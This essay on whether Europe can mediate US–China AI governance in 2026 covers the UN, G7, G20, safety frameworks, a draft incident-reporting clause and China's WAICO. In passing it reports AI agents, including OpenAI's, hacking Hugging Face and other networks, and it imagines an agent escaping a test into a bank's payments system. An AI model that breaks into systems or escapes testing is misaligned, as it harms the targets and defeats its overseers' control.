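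The limit on military subjects does not apply to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, France, Britain and Russia each have a veto. France convened a meeting there on AI and international security on 23 September 2026, chaired by its foreign minister, Barrot, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

He had invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Amodei of Anthropic wanted common standards for testing models and "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked that summer, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents.

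The biological ban would be easy to sign but would add little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from making such weapons by any method, and both the United States and China belong to it. A useful text would have to set out what developers must do to stop terrorists from getting help from a model, which again raises the question of testing.

Governments kept to familiar positions. Barrot called for an international framework, and the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Kratsios, for the United States, told the Council that it could not govern technology it did not understand, and that international bodies should concentrate on sharing best practices. Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme"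 to control AI the day before, and he used a similar phrase at APEC in November.

The French meeting can't have given Washington and Beijing the idea for the incident channel they announced within days, though the channel resembles what Amodei and Delangue had asked for. The two governments were already discussing a notification system for serious AI incidents, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

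A more ambitious drafting effort had begun outside government. In September 2025 Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter, at the UN. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to find ways to enforce these limits. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio, Hinton, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The French Centre for AI Safety was one of the organisers.

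The letter gave examples of red lines but left the choice to governments, which helped it attract a wide range of signatures and postponed the hardest drafting. A year later, eight of the 27 EU governments backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. By early December 2026 there was no sign that Washington and Beijing would agree on red lines before the deadline.

### How the International AI Safety Report gets written

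The *International AI Safety Report* is much more specific about frontier risks than UN texts are, perhaps because its writers, unlike UN negotiators, do not have to satisfy governments. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

More than 30 people write the report. They send early drafts to specialists in each subject, then show a combined draft to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments. The advisers give technical comments, and the writers decide which to accept. Bengio has final responsibility. The UK government (2024) published rules for the report that call for efforts to reach consensus and allow the report to record any remaining dissent.

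Climate scientists work under tighter political control. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to deny the findings later. Governments cannot remove sentences from the AI report, but they also do not have to stand behind them.

Abby Warren, a US Commerce Department official, was still on the advisory panel in July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. China had nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the EU had sent Juha Heikkilä of its AI Office. By February 2026 the United States was no longer listed, and it declined to support the edition published that month.

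Americans did much of the work on Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) anyway. The listed contributors include researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. From China, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang served as senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, was one of the writers. No Chinese AI company appears among the industry reviewers, which matters because the companies know things about their models that academics do not.

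The UN has already picked up some of the report's language. Five months after Bengio and colleagues wrote of an "evidence dilemma", the UN panel used the same term for the same problem. Bengio leads both groups, and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the UN panel. The simplest explanation is that people who worked on the report brought the term to the panel.

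### Three safety frameworks compared

A common standard would have to fit the rules developers already follow. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that this is easier than it sounds because the major powers have begun to agree on four catastrophic risks, on testing before release and on incident reporting. It is an opinion article about a proposed global compact, so it stresses the similarities. Comparing three actual texts gives a more mixed result.

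The European text is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. The Chinese text is the voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the same month. The American text is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| | EU code | Shanghai framework | OpenAI framework |
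|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Thresholds | Risk levels that each developer defines and justifies | "Yellow lines" as early warnings, "red lines" for intolerable risk | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability |
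| Tests | Before release, normally with some outside evaluators | Before release | Before release, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | To the EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Rapid reporting under Chinese frameworks generally, according to GCSP | No deadline for telling a government; state laws set one |

Biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks appear in all three columns, so one list could cover them without much argument. Manipulation would be harder to include. GCSP counts it among the four risks that nobody disputes, but in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks and now handles it under other policies. An American negotiator might also suspect that a rule against manipulation would give Beijing a respectable reason for censorship. A drafter should probably leave manipulation out.

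The frameworks differ on loss of control mostly in how they classify abilities. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, and treats a model's ability to copy itself or undermine its safeguards as a subject for further research. The Shanghai framework and the EU code put such abilities under loss of control. A common text could list the abilities, which testers can look for, and avoid the argument over what to call them.

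Compute thresholds will cause more trouble because they differ. The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ training operations. GCSP reports that a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶, and that South Korea uses roughly the same figure. California's law on frontier models also starts at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore come under the European rules but fall below the other thresholds.

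The EU could accept the higher threshold in an international text and keep its own for the European market, but it would then be adopting one that others had set. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ two years before California's law did. The similarity doesn't prove that others copied the order, but the European threshold has not become the international standard.

All three frameworks provide for testing before release, and a shared text could describe a testing procedure while each country keeps the dangerous details to itself. The text might require a developer to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, record how hard the testers tried to get that help, and report the result to its own government. Trump's executive order of June 2026 is partly compatible with this. According to GCSP, it directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government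 up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it rejects compulsory licensing. A common text could therefore describe good testing but could not make it a condition of a licence.

### One clause for three systems

Incident reporting is the most promising subject for a single clause, because the new channel needs one. The clause could read: "A developer shall tell its government within 72 hours of learning that one of its AI systems has entered another party's computers without permission." It would not require a compute threshold or a decision on whether the system was "super intelligence". New York's new law sets a period of about 72 hours, according to GCSP, which recommends the same for a common rule.

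The EU code would need a small change. It allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but only two for an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. California's law normally allows 15 days. The incident categories also differ, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which cites research comparing California's law with the AI Act. California's "critical safety incident" has no direct equivalent in the EU. A clause that describes the event itself avoids this mismatch.

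The 72-hour deadline would not have fixed the slow detection in Anthropic's case, because the clock starts only when the developer finds out. The drafter would have to require developers to look for incidents, perhaps by searching the records of every cyber test within a week. The drafter would also have to add a sentence specifying when the government must warn the affected country. American officials would examine that sentence most closely, since it commits the state as well as the company.

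The same research identified near misses as a gap in existing reporting rules. A developer that catches an agent just before it reaches an outside network may not have to report it to anyone. Aviation regulators learned long ago that near misses provide information about future accidents without the harm of an actual one. A European draft that covered near misses would add to American practice.

OpenAI has already signed the EU code, along with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so a European text does guide some of the leading American developers. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese company. It is disputed whether signing changes a company's behaviour outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a developer can keep the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures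 apply to the model itself, and nobody will build a second, less safe version for other markets. This second argument seems stronger for testing and safeguards, which a company does once, than for reporting, since a company can easily inform one government and not another.

Other countries have copied Europe's AI terminology more readily than its legal obligations. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

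### Two forums without China

Europeans have had more success at drafting where China is absent. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and later signatories include Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate the text, but China did not take part. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven were Latin American and none was African.

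The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The Biden administration signed the treaty, but the United States has not ratified it. Even if China could join, it would be signing a treaty about democracy that does rather little to address catastrophic risk.

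The network of AI safety institutes deals more directly with common safety standards. Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their specialists have run joint tests on models and AI agents. Any common standard will depend on this kind of work, which is how testers find out that two laboratories can follow the same instructions and get different results.

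The network's members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the American institute did in 2025. If the change helped keep American experts involved, it was a sensible concession, and it shows that drafters can sometimes satisfy Washington by changing a name while the work continues. China's absence is harder to fix. Some of the network's value comes from allies sharing results they would not show to Chinese officials, so it would do better to publish its testing methods than to invite Beijing to join.

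### Whether anyone reuses the wording

Sceptics think these efforts produce little more than documents. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how AI is used within their borders. The UN vote supports his argument, since Washington let a carefully negotiated resolution pass and then attacked the bodies that the resolution created.

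In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio says he does not expect treaties soon, but that coordination can be informal and meetings help it happen. Defenders of drafting can add that a multilateral document's wording can be useful even if Washington does not accept the document. American and Chinese officials who have to define an "incident" in a hurry might take a good definition from a UN report or the EU code without citing it. Trump objects to rules made by many countries, but he would not object in the same way to wording that two countries borrowed from them.

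The hope that European drafts will shape US–China agreements on AI is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far. No published US–China text on AI contains wording that anyone has traced to a European draft. France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, and an official from the United Arab Emirates wrote up a governance meeting in Geneva in ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). The ITU suggested that the statement could be valuable input to the UN dialogue the following year. The four areas of convergence from that dialogue do not mention the statement. They share some of its general themes, but those themes appear in almost every document on AI governance.

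The nearest thing to a precedent comes from nuclear weapons policy. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised in a joint paper to "maintain human control" over decisions on nuclear use, and American officials later urged China and Russia to make the same promise. When Biden and Xi met in November 2024, the White House used the same phrase to describe what they had agreed. The promise reflected existing American policy, so France and Britain may have contributed little beyond their signatures. But the United States did bring wording from a text that two European governments had signed into an understanding with China.

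## Europe's standing in Washington

The nearest precedent for European wording in a US–China understanding dates from Joe Biden's presidency. Under Donald Trump, the clearest test of whether Washington will take up a European idea on AI risk came from France in the autumn of 2026. France chaired the Group of Seven (G7), which includes the United States but not China, so it was not trying to mediate between them. But it was asking American officials to accept Europeans in a role that touches on the safety of American models, as premise 5 requires.

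### France's plan for a safety group

The French had some reason for optimism. The G7 digital ministers had agreed a declaration in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026). At the leaders' summit in Evian in June, all the members agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto.

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, tried to set up a body to act on these words. She held ministerial meetings in September and October and asked the other governments to commit to a high-level group that would test the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. On 4 November, she told the French Senate that she had failed. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relays her account as reported by Politico Europe.

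The United States took part in the October meeting, which was held online on the 20th. France, as chair, issued a statement alone because the members had not agreed on a joint one. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement, using the Japanese government's provisional translation. The statement covers cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release, and most of this would have fit the agenda of the Bletchley Park summit.

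The statement is much weaker on the group itself, mentioning a high-level group only as one option for coordinating four existing G7 channels for digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. There is a decent case for coordinating them. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and got into a European payments network, cybersecurity agencies would want the addresses it had used, central banks would have to decide whether to halt payments, and diplomats would ask whether a foreign state was responsible. At present, they would all put their questions through separate groups.

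But coordinating four committees is a smaller job than testing frontier models, the job Le Hénanff described to the Senate. France may have scaled the proposal back to win agreement, or the ministers may never have settled what the group was for.

### Why the United States refused

Le Hénanff said the United States was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026) reports that a White House official told Politico that France's proposed body lacked clearly defined responsibilities and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official also pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

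France could wait if the Americans only wanted to finish their own assessment, and it could write a better proposal if they thought this one was vague, a point on which the official was probably right. But rewriting the proposal won't help if the Americans believe their own arrangements are enough.

Most of the other evidence supports this last explanation. At the G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, where Michael Kratsios met China's science minister, the Americans pressed members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Rozen in *Les États-Unis vont plaider en faveur d'une réglementation non interventionniste*. Kratsios told the delegates that policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as an unprecedented problem, Rozen and Whittington report in *Les États-Unis prônent une approche non interventionniste en matière de réglementation*. Saillofest (2026) reports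 in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* that in late September Washington refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models to independent evaluation, and that the US government was to have access first. Since the administration would not let in evaluators whom American companies were ready to admit, it was unlikely to welcome a group set up with six other governments.

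As with the UN's scientific panel, Washington let general wording pass and objected once somebody tried to give it members and a job.

The refusal looks strange because the same administration had promised China an incident channel a few weeks earlier, and it can hardly trust French officials less than Chinese ones. The most likely explanation is that the channel helps protect the Americans against Chinese retaliation for an accident. French officials might be furious about the same accident, but they would not respond with force, and the Americans can call them without a dedicated channel.

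The exchange within the G7 would also be lopsided, and better drafting would not change this, because nearly all of the group's frontier models are American. The United States would supply most of the models the group tested and hear a good deal of criticism in return.

Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December. That left little time, since the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 (G7 Research Group, 2025) and will then control the agenda. Meanwhile, she said, France would go ahead with other Europeans, using its national institute for AI evaluation and safety, INESIA, and its public research institute for digital science, Inria. These institutes may well design good tests, but they can run them only on models they can access.

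### The order that cut off foreign users

Europeans had learned in June how easily they could lose access to American AI models. In the week before the Evian summit, the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic complied by suspending the models for every customer. The administration cited a national security concern but did not specify it, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026).

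Both sides cared so much about access to Mythos because wide access would help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic developed the model to find flaws in computer code. A bank in Frankfurt could use it to search its own software and repair weaknesses before a criminal found them. Without it, the bank would have to rely on older tools or wait for somebody else to report the flaws. However, each new user might misuse the model or have their account stolen, and nobody has a reliable way of giving access only to defenders.

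Emmanuel Macron accepted that the Americans had a real security concern, but Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reports that he called the decision "a bad thing" in some respects and warned that excessive nationalism could undermine cooperation. A French deputy was harsher, telling the Assemblée nationale that AI was no longer a market but a weapon, and that the talk of cybersecurity hid a strategy of domination. But an order motivated only by caution would have cut off the same European users overnight. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a research institute in Brussels, made the more useful point to Chan that countries in this position are extremely vulnerable, whatever the reason for the order.

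At Evian the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the restriction. It would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models, which they could use to strengthen their cyberdefences against rivals such as China. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes the scheme's supporters as saying that anyone who did not want China to catch up should let trusted partners exchange innovations. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress within weeks and said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment.

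### How dependence weakens a broker

European governments have limited influence in Washington, and in June they used much of it to seek access to Mythos. A minister who has just asked for that access is in a weak position to ask, at the same meeting, for a testing regime the Americans dislike. Even without an American threat, the minister may also worry that public criticism will push the country down the list of trusted partners.

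Access also affects what a drafter knows. To propose a rule on when a model's hacking ability should trigger extra safeguards, for example, specialists at the EU's AI Office would need to test the newest models against realistic targets and see where older tests stopped giving useful results. If they had only last year's models, they would have to rely on figures from the American developer or the American government, which Chinese officials could read without European help.

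The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because the Commission may be unable to inspect a model or fine its developer if the US government keeps the model off the EU market. European officials could therefore have the least legal power over the most dangerous systems.

The case for trusted partners has another drawback. Its supporters asked for American technology by offering to help keep China behind, which would make Europe a biased mediator. A biased mediator can still be useful, but only if it can influence the side it favours. Europeans would be taking Washington's side in return for a supply of models, with no assurance that Washington would listen to them about anything else.

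### Von der Leyen's alliance

Ursula von der Leyen argued for a US–Europe AI alliance at the Evian summit's lunch for technology executives. She said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. "We use each other's trusted technology," she said, adding that American and European financial systems were connected. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, she also praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful new models responsibly.

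This was generous, given that an American order had cut off European users only days earlier. It was probably also tactical, since an ally may regain access sooner than a critic. She had a point about the banks. If a model like Mythos helped criminals break into a large European bank, American banks that lend to it or clear payments through it could lose money within hours. American officials therefore have a selfish reason to help Europeans defend themselves, which is a more reliable basis for cooperation than friendship.

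Several people at the lunch wanted a broader alliance. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed cooperation on structured access to frontier models and a trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. A European government might join for good reasons, including safer models and a reliable supply of chips. It would then belong to one side, and its usefulness to an agreement with China would depend on how much the United States consulted its coalition partners.

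### Pax Silica

The US already leads a coalition on AI hardware, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and computing for AI. The EU joined it in June 2026 after French objections. Fortune (2026) described two anxieties at the Evian summit, about the G7 countries' dependence on Chinese supply chains and their dependence on American AI. Pax Silica offers some protection against the first, and membership keeps the EU close to the government that controls American AI. In return, the EU brings ASML's chip-making machines.

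According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact and hoped members would endorse it in San Francisco on 15 November. EU governments objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate.

"Economic security" can cover almost any restriction on trade, so a government that signs a loosely worded pact may later be told that it promised to copy export controls it had no part in writing. The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", and European lawyers would have to work out whether a commitment on superintelligence covered all, some or none of them. A promise to remove obstacles between partners could also give American companies a new argument against the Act.

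The White House was dismissing the French plan as poorly defined at almost the same time as Europeans were making the same complaint about the American pact, and both may well have been right. The November dispute shows that European governments are willing to resist Washington from inside an American coalition when their own laws are at stake, and a broker needs some of that independence. But those governments were defending European rules, which is easier than persuading the United States to change its own.

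### Customer, regulator or ally

Sceptics think American officials see Europe mainly as a market, and otherwise as a regulator. Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told Rozen that it had become more urgent for the administration to keep the rest of the world inside the American technology ecosystem. Elon Musk complained in his speech to the G20 technology meeting that EU policy holds companies back. Officials who see Europe this way will try to sell it models and fight its fines, and will have no particular reason to consult it before a meeting with the Chinese.

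This reading accounts for much of what happened in 2026. The Americans discussed a scheme to give the Europeans access after they asked for it in June, but told France to wait when it asked for a safety group in October.

Europe has some power as a customer, provided that it can buy elsewhere. Chilukuri's warning makes sense only because the alternatives are improving. According to Rozen, Chinese "open-weight" models, whose core components anyone can download, are gaining on the leading American systems, and even American companies are starting to use them. Macron's remark about AI that can be shut off was aimed at this worry. But a customer's leverage helps it get more of the product. In June it worked in favour of wider access to a model that the US government considered a security risk. That may have been the right policy for European cyberdefence, but it did not bring limits on AI any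 closer.

The opposing argument is that Europe's closeness to the United States makes its advice more credible in Washington. In Kydd's account of mediation, a government believes bad news when it comes from a friend. If Beijing offered to report AI incidents in return for some easing of chip export controls, American officials would suspect a trick. European governments rely on American models and chips and would suffer if China gained a dangerous advantage, so American officials would have some reason to trust their advice to accept the offer.

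That is a good argument, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is that American officials regard the Europeans as friends on this subject, which the quarrels over regulation and Greenland have made less certain. The second is that the Europeans know something about Chinese intentions that the Americans don't. This was more plausible in 2025, when the US and China weren't holding official talks on AI, than it is now that Bessent can question Chinese officials himself.

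Europeans might do better by working with Americans who already share their aims. At Evian, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London, asked the G20 meeting for safety tests of AI systems. The White House would find it harder to call a European proposal an attack on American business if the companies it would bind supported it. The proposal could still fail, since the companies themselves wanted independent evaluators in September and did not get them.

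### Has Europe ever changed an American position?

In a convincing example of European influence, Washington would have held a position on AI risk and changed it after Europeans asked, and there would be no simpler explanation for the change than their request.

Britain has the best claim of any European country to have influenced American AI policy. The Biden administration announced its own AI safety institute during the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, less than a week after Rishi Sunak had announced the British one. The British example may have influenced the timing, and perhaps the name. But Biden had signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit opened, so his officials already wanted to know what frontier models could do. Any influence was also Britain's rather than the EU's, and the Biden administration has since left office.

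The Evian text is a weaker candidate. American officials accepted "impartial evaluations" under a French chair, after France had failed to get their signature at an earlier summit it hosted. But the phrase doesn't specify who would do the evaluations or whether they would cover the newest models. France's attempt to answer those questions in October showed how little the Americans thought they had conceded.

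Trump also changed his tone, publicly rejecting guardrails in September but promising joint ones with Xi Jinping in November. American AI agents had broken into other people's systems that summer, and Xi, the leader of the only rival in the race, was willing to discuss the problem. These events explain the change more simply than European influence does, although European leaders had been asking for guardrails for years.

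The Iran nuclear talks are a better precedent from outside AI. The United States joined them three years after the Europeans opened them, which is a reason for Europe to be patient. But Washington had more use for a European process then, because it could not easily talk to Iran itself.

No case on AI risk clearly meets the conditions, so anyone who relies on European influence in Washington is relying on something unproven. Europe may still have had some effect, because private advice leaves few traces and officials rarely admit that a foreigner changed their minds.

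### Britain's plan for the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, will make the next attempt. He takes over the presidency of the G20 from Trump in Miami in December 2026, and wants its leaders to agree an AI safety "pact" when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China, so he would be dealing with both powers at once. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, few people know what the pact would contain. Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks.

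This caution is sensible after the French experience. Private talks would let American officials object before anyone announced a new body. One person familiar with the British discussions spoke of building something close to a "coalition of the willing", the name for the group of countries planning security guarantees for Ukraine. That model suits a government prepared to go ahead without countries that decline to join, but a pact on frontier models that excluded the United States would leave out most of those models.

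Burnham could start with a definition of "incident", which the US–China channel still lacks. Writing one would require no committee, secretariat or inspector. If Washington refused even that, it would be hard to still believe that France's plan failed because it was vague or bureaucratic.

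## Europe's standing in Beijing

Burnham's G20 pact would need China's agreement as well as America's, so premise 5 applies to China too. Chinese officials have been friendlier to Europeans on AI than American officials were in the autumn of 2026. They have invited Europeans to briefings and forums and, according to one report, into a new international organisation. But China could want Europe as a customer or as a member of its organisation without wanting it as a mediator.

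### What the official talks cover

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Paris in May 2024, he and Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. It supported safe AI in general terms, and China said it was ready to take part in the summit France was planning for 2025. China attended and signed the summit statement, which the United States refused to sign. The declaration therefore helped France somewhat as host, but it didn't establish a procedure for either government to report an accident to the other.

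The EU has its own digital dialogue with China. The agenda for the September 2023 meeting in Beijing covered AI, data rules and the safety of goods sold online, and EU officials described their draft AI Act. The EU–China summit of July 2025 produced a joint statement on climate change but none on AI.

Chinese commerce minister Wang Wentao and EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič co-chaired the first meeting of a newer forum, the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC), in Brussels on 29 June 2026. The forum's main objective is to "strengthen dialogue at ministerial level on trade and investment policies", according to the Chinese commerce ministry's *Joint press statement of the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC)* (2026). The ministry's *Minister Wang Wentao and European Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič Co-Chair the First Meeting* (2026) lists four workstreams: balancing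 trade and investment, export controls, intellectual property, and reform of the World Trade Organization. None covers loss of control, biological misuse or AI incidents.

The two sides did discuss AI, but as a trade matter. A commerce ministry spokesman said they had discussed "expanding cooperation in AI and green transition" as a way to increase trade, according to *China, EU to hold 2nd meeting under trade and investment consultation mechanism* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. This doesn't rule out a safety role later, since American and Chinese trade negotiators ended up handling AI incidents too. Šefčovič and Wang could add AI safety to their agenda, though they would need specialists from outside their departments.

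Three days after the trade meeting, China's mission to the EU briefed more than 150 people in Brussels on Chinese AI policy. Officials from the Commission, the European Council and the European Parliament attended, according to a Chinese readout in EIN Presswire's *The Mission of China to the EU Holds the Third Event* (2026). Yu Xiaohui, who heads a Chinese research academy for information technology, gave the lecture and took questions. A briefing this large is a reasonable way to learn about Chinese policy, but it is poorly suited to discussing a laboratory's mistakes.

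Climate diplomacy offers a better model. According to the EEAS, China's first vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, and Teresa Ribera, an executive vice-president of the Commission, co-chaired a meeting of the EU–China high-level dialogue on climate and the environment. They discussed domestic policies and international negotiations. Officials have a reason to prepare if they know a vice premier will chair the next meeting, and a vice premier can overrule a ministry that doesn't want to cooperate.

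An AI dialogue at that level could start with what each side requires of a developer whose AI agent has broken into somebody's network. The EU could describe its legal reporting duties, and China could explain how its reporting frameworks work in practice. Neither side would have to reveal how its models work. *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, from the French institute Ifri, considers cooperation on AI safety necessary even though it expects competition and rivalry to continue. Officials can discuss technical standards, the paper's subject, without first settling their larger quarrels.

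Europeans already have access to Xi. Macron visited China in December 2025 and, as Quartz (2026) reports, spoke with him around the Evian summit, where China had no seat. But they lack a regular meeting where someone would be expected to follow up on what the leaders said about AI.

### China's new AI organisation

China has put more effort into an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Its stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

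AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The entertainment site Supercar Blondie printed a full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, and its regional totals match AsiaOne's. The list includes Oman, whose sultan brought American and Iranian officials together in 2013. China's organisation already has a member with a better record as a go-between than most European states.

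No EU or G7 country was among WAICO's founders, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, but other European states have joined. They include Russia and Belarus, as well as Serbia, a candidate for EU membership. Georgia, another candidate, signed on 31 July, according to a Chinese foreign ministry readout in EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, WAICO had 38 signatories.

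Countries that sign the agreement must still ratify or accept it. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify, according to a November statement by its foreign ministry. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). In early December the organisation was still too new to be judged fairly by its results.

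WAICO's relation to the United Nations is disputed. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Yet UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called the body a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. Both descriptions can be accurate, because WAICO is legally separate from the UN but its members promise to uphold the UN Charter. The separation matters for Europe because Spain and other Europeans have worked to make the UN the place where every country discusses AI.

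### What WAICO would do about dangerous models

WAICO's declared tasks include coordinating approaches to AI safety, but most of the concrete promises concern access to the technology. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and spoke of cooperation centres in other regions and an AI system to warn of severe weather. These might be very useful to the countries that receive them, but none restricts what a Chinese or American laboratory may build.

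In August the Slovak think tank CEIAS asked several experts what the organisation was for, and published their answers in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Michael Caster, of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, sees the organisation as a way to make state control over information look like normal international practice. He points out that an institution can do this gradually by training officials and setting technical standards, even if its declarations have little effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar argument about Beijing's wider diplomacy, and adds that Washington's withdrawal from talks on digital rules has left China more room.

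Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, is less alarmed. She thinks WAICO so far looks like a way to group AI projects that China was already running with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding or how it will work. She also sees a possible benefit for safety. Studies have found that the safeguards on some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those on comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter tests, it would better protect users in many countries.

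That benefit would be worth having because many Chinese models are open-weight, and a developer can't recall such a model after somebody finds a fault. Testing before release is the last chance to fix a fault in every copy. But Blablová's hope depends on WAICO asking Chinese companies to do this testing. WAICO attracts members by offering cheap access to those companies' models, and because it exists partly to spread them, it may be reluctant to delay their release.

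### An invitation that Brussels says it did not receive

On 23 October, Rapporteur (formerly Euractiv) reported that Beijing had proposed that the EU join WAICO. The Commission had told experts from the member states about the offer earlier that week, according to Philenews' *Κίνα προς ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek-language account of the report. Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the same day that Brussels had received no official invitation.

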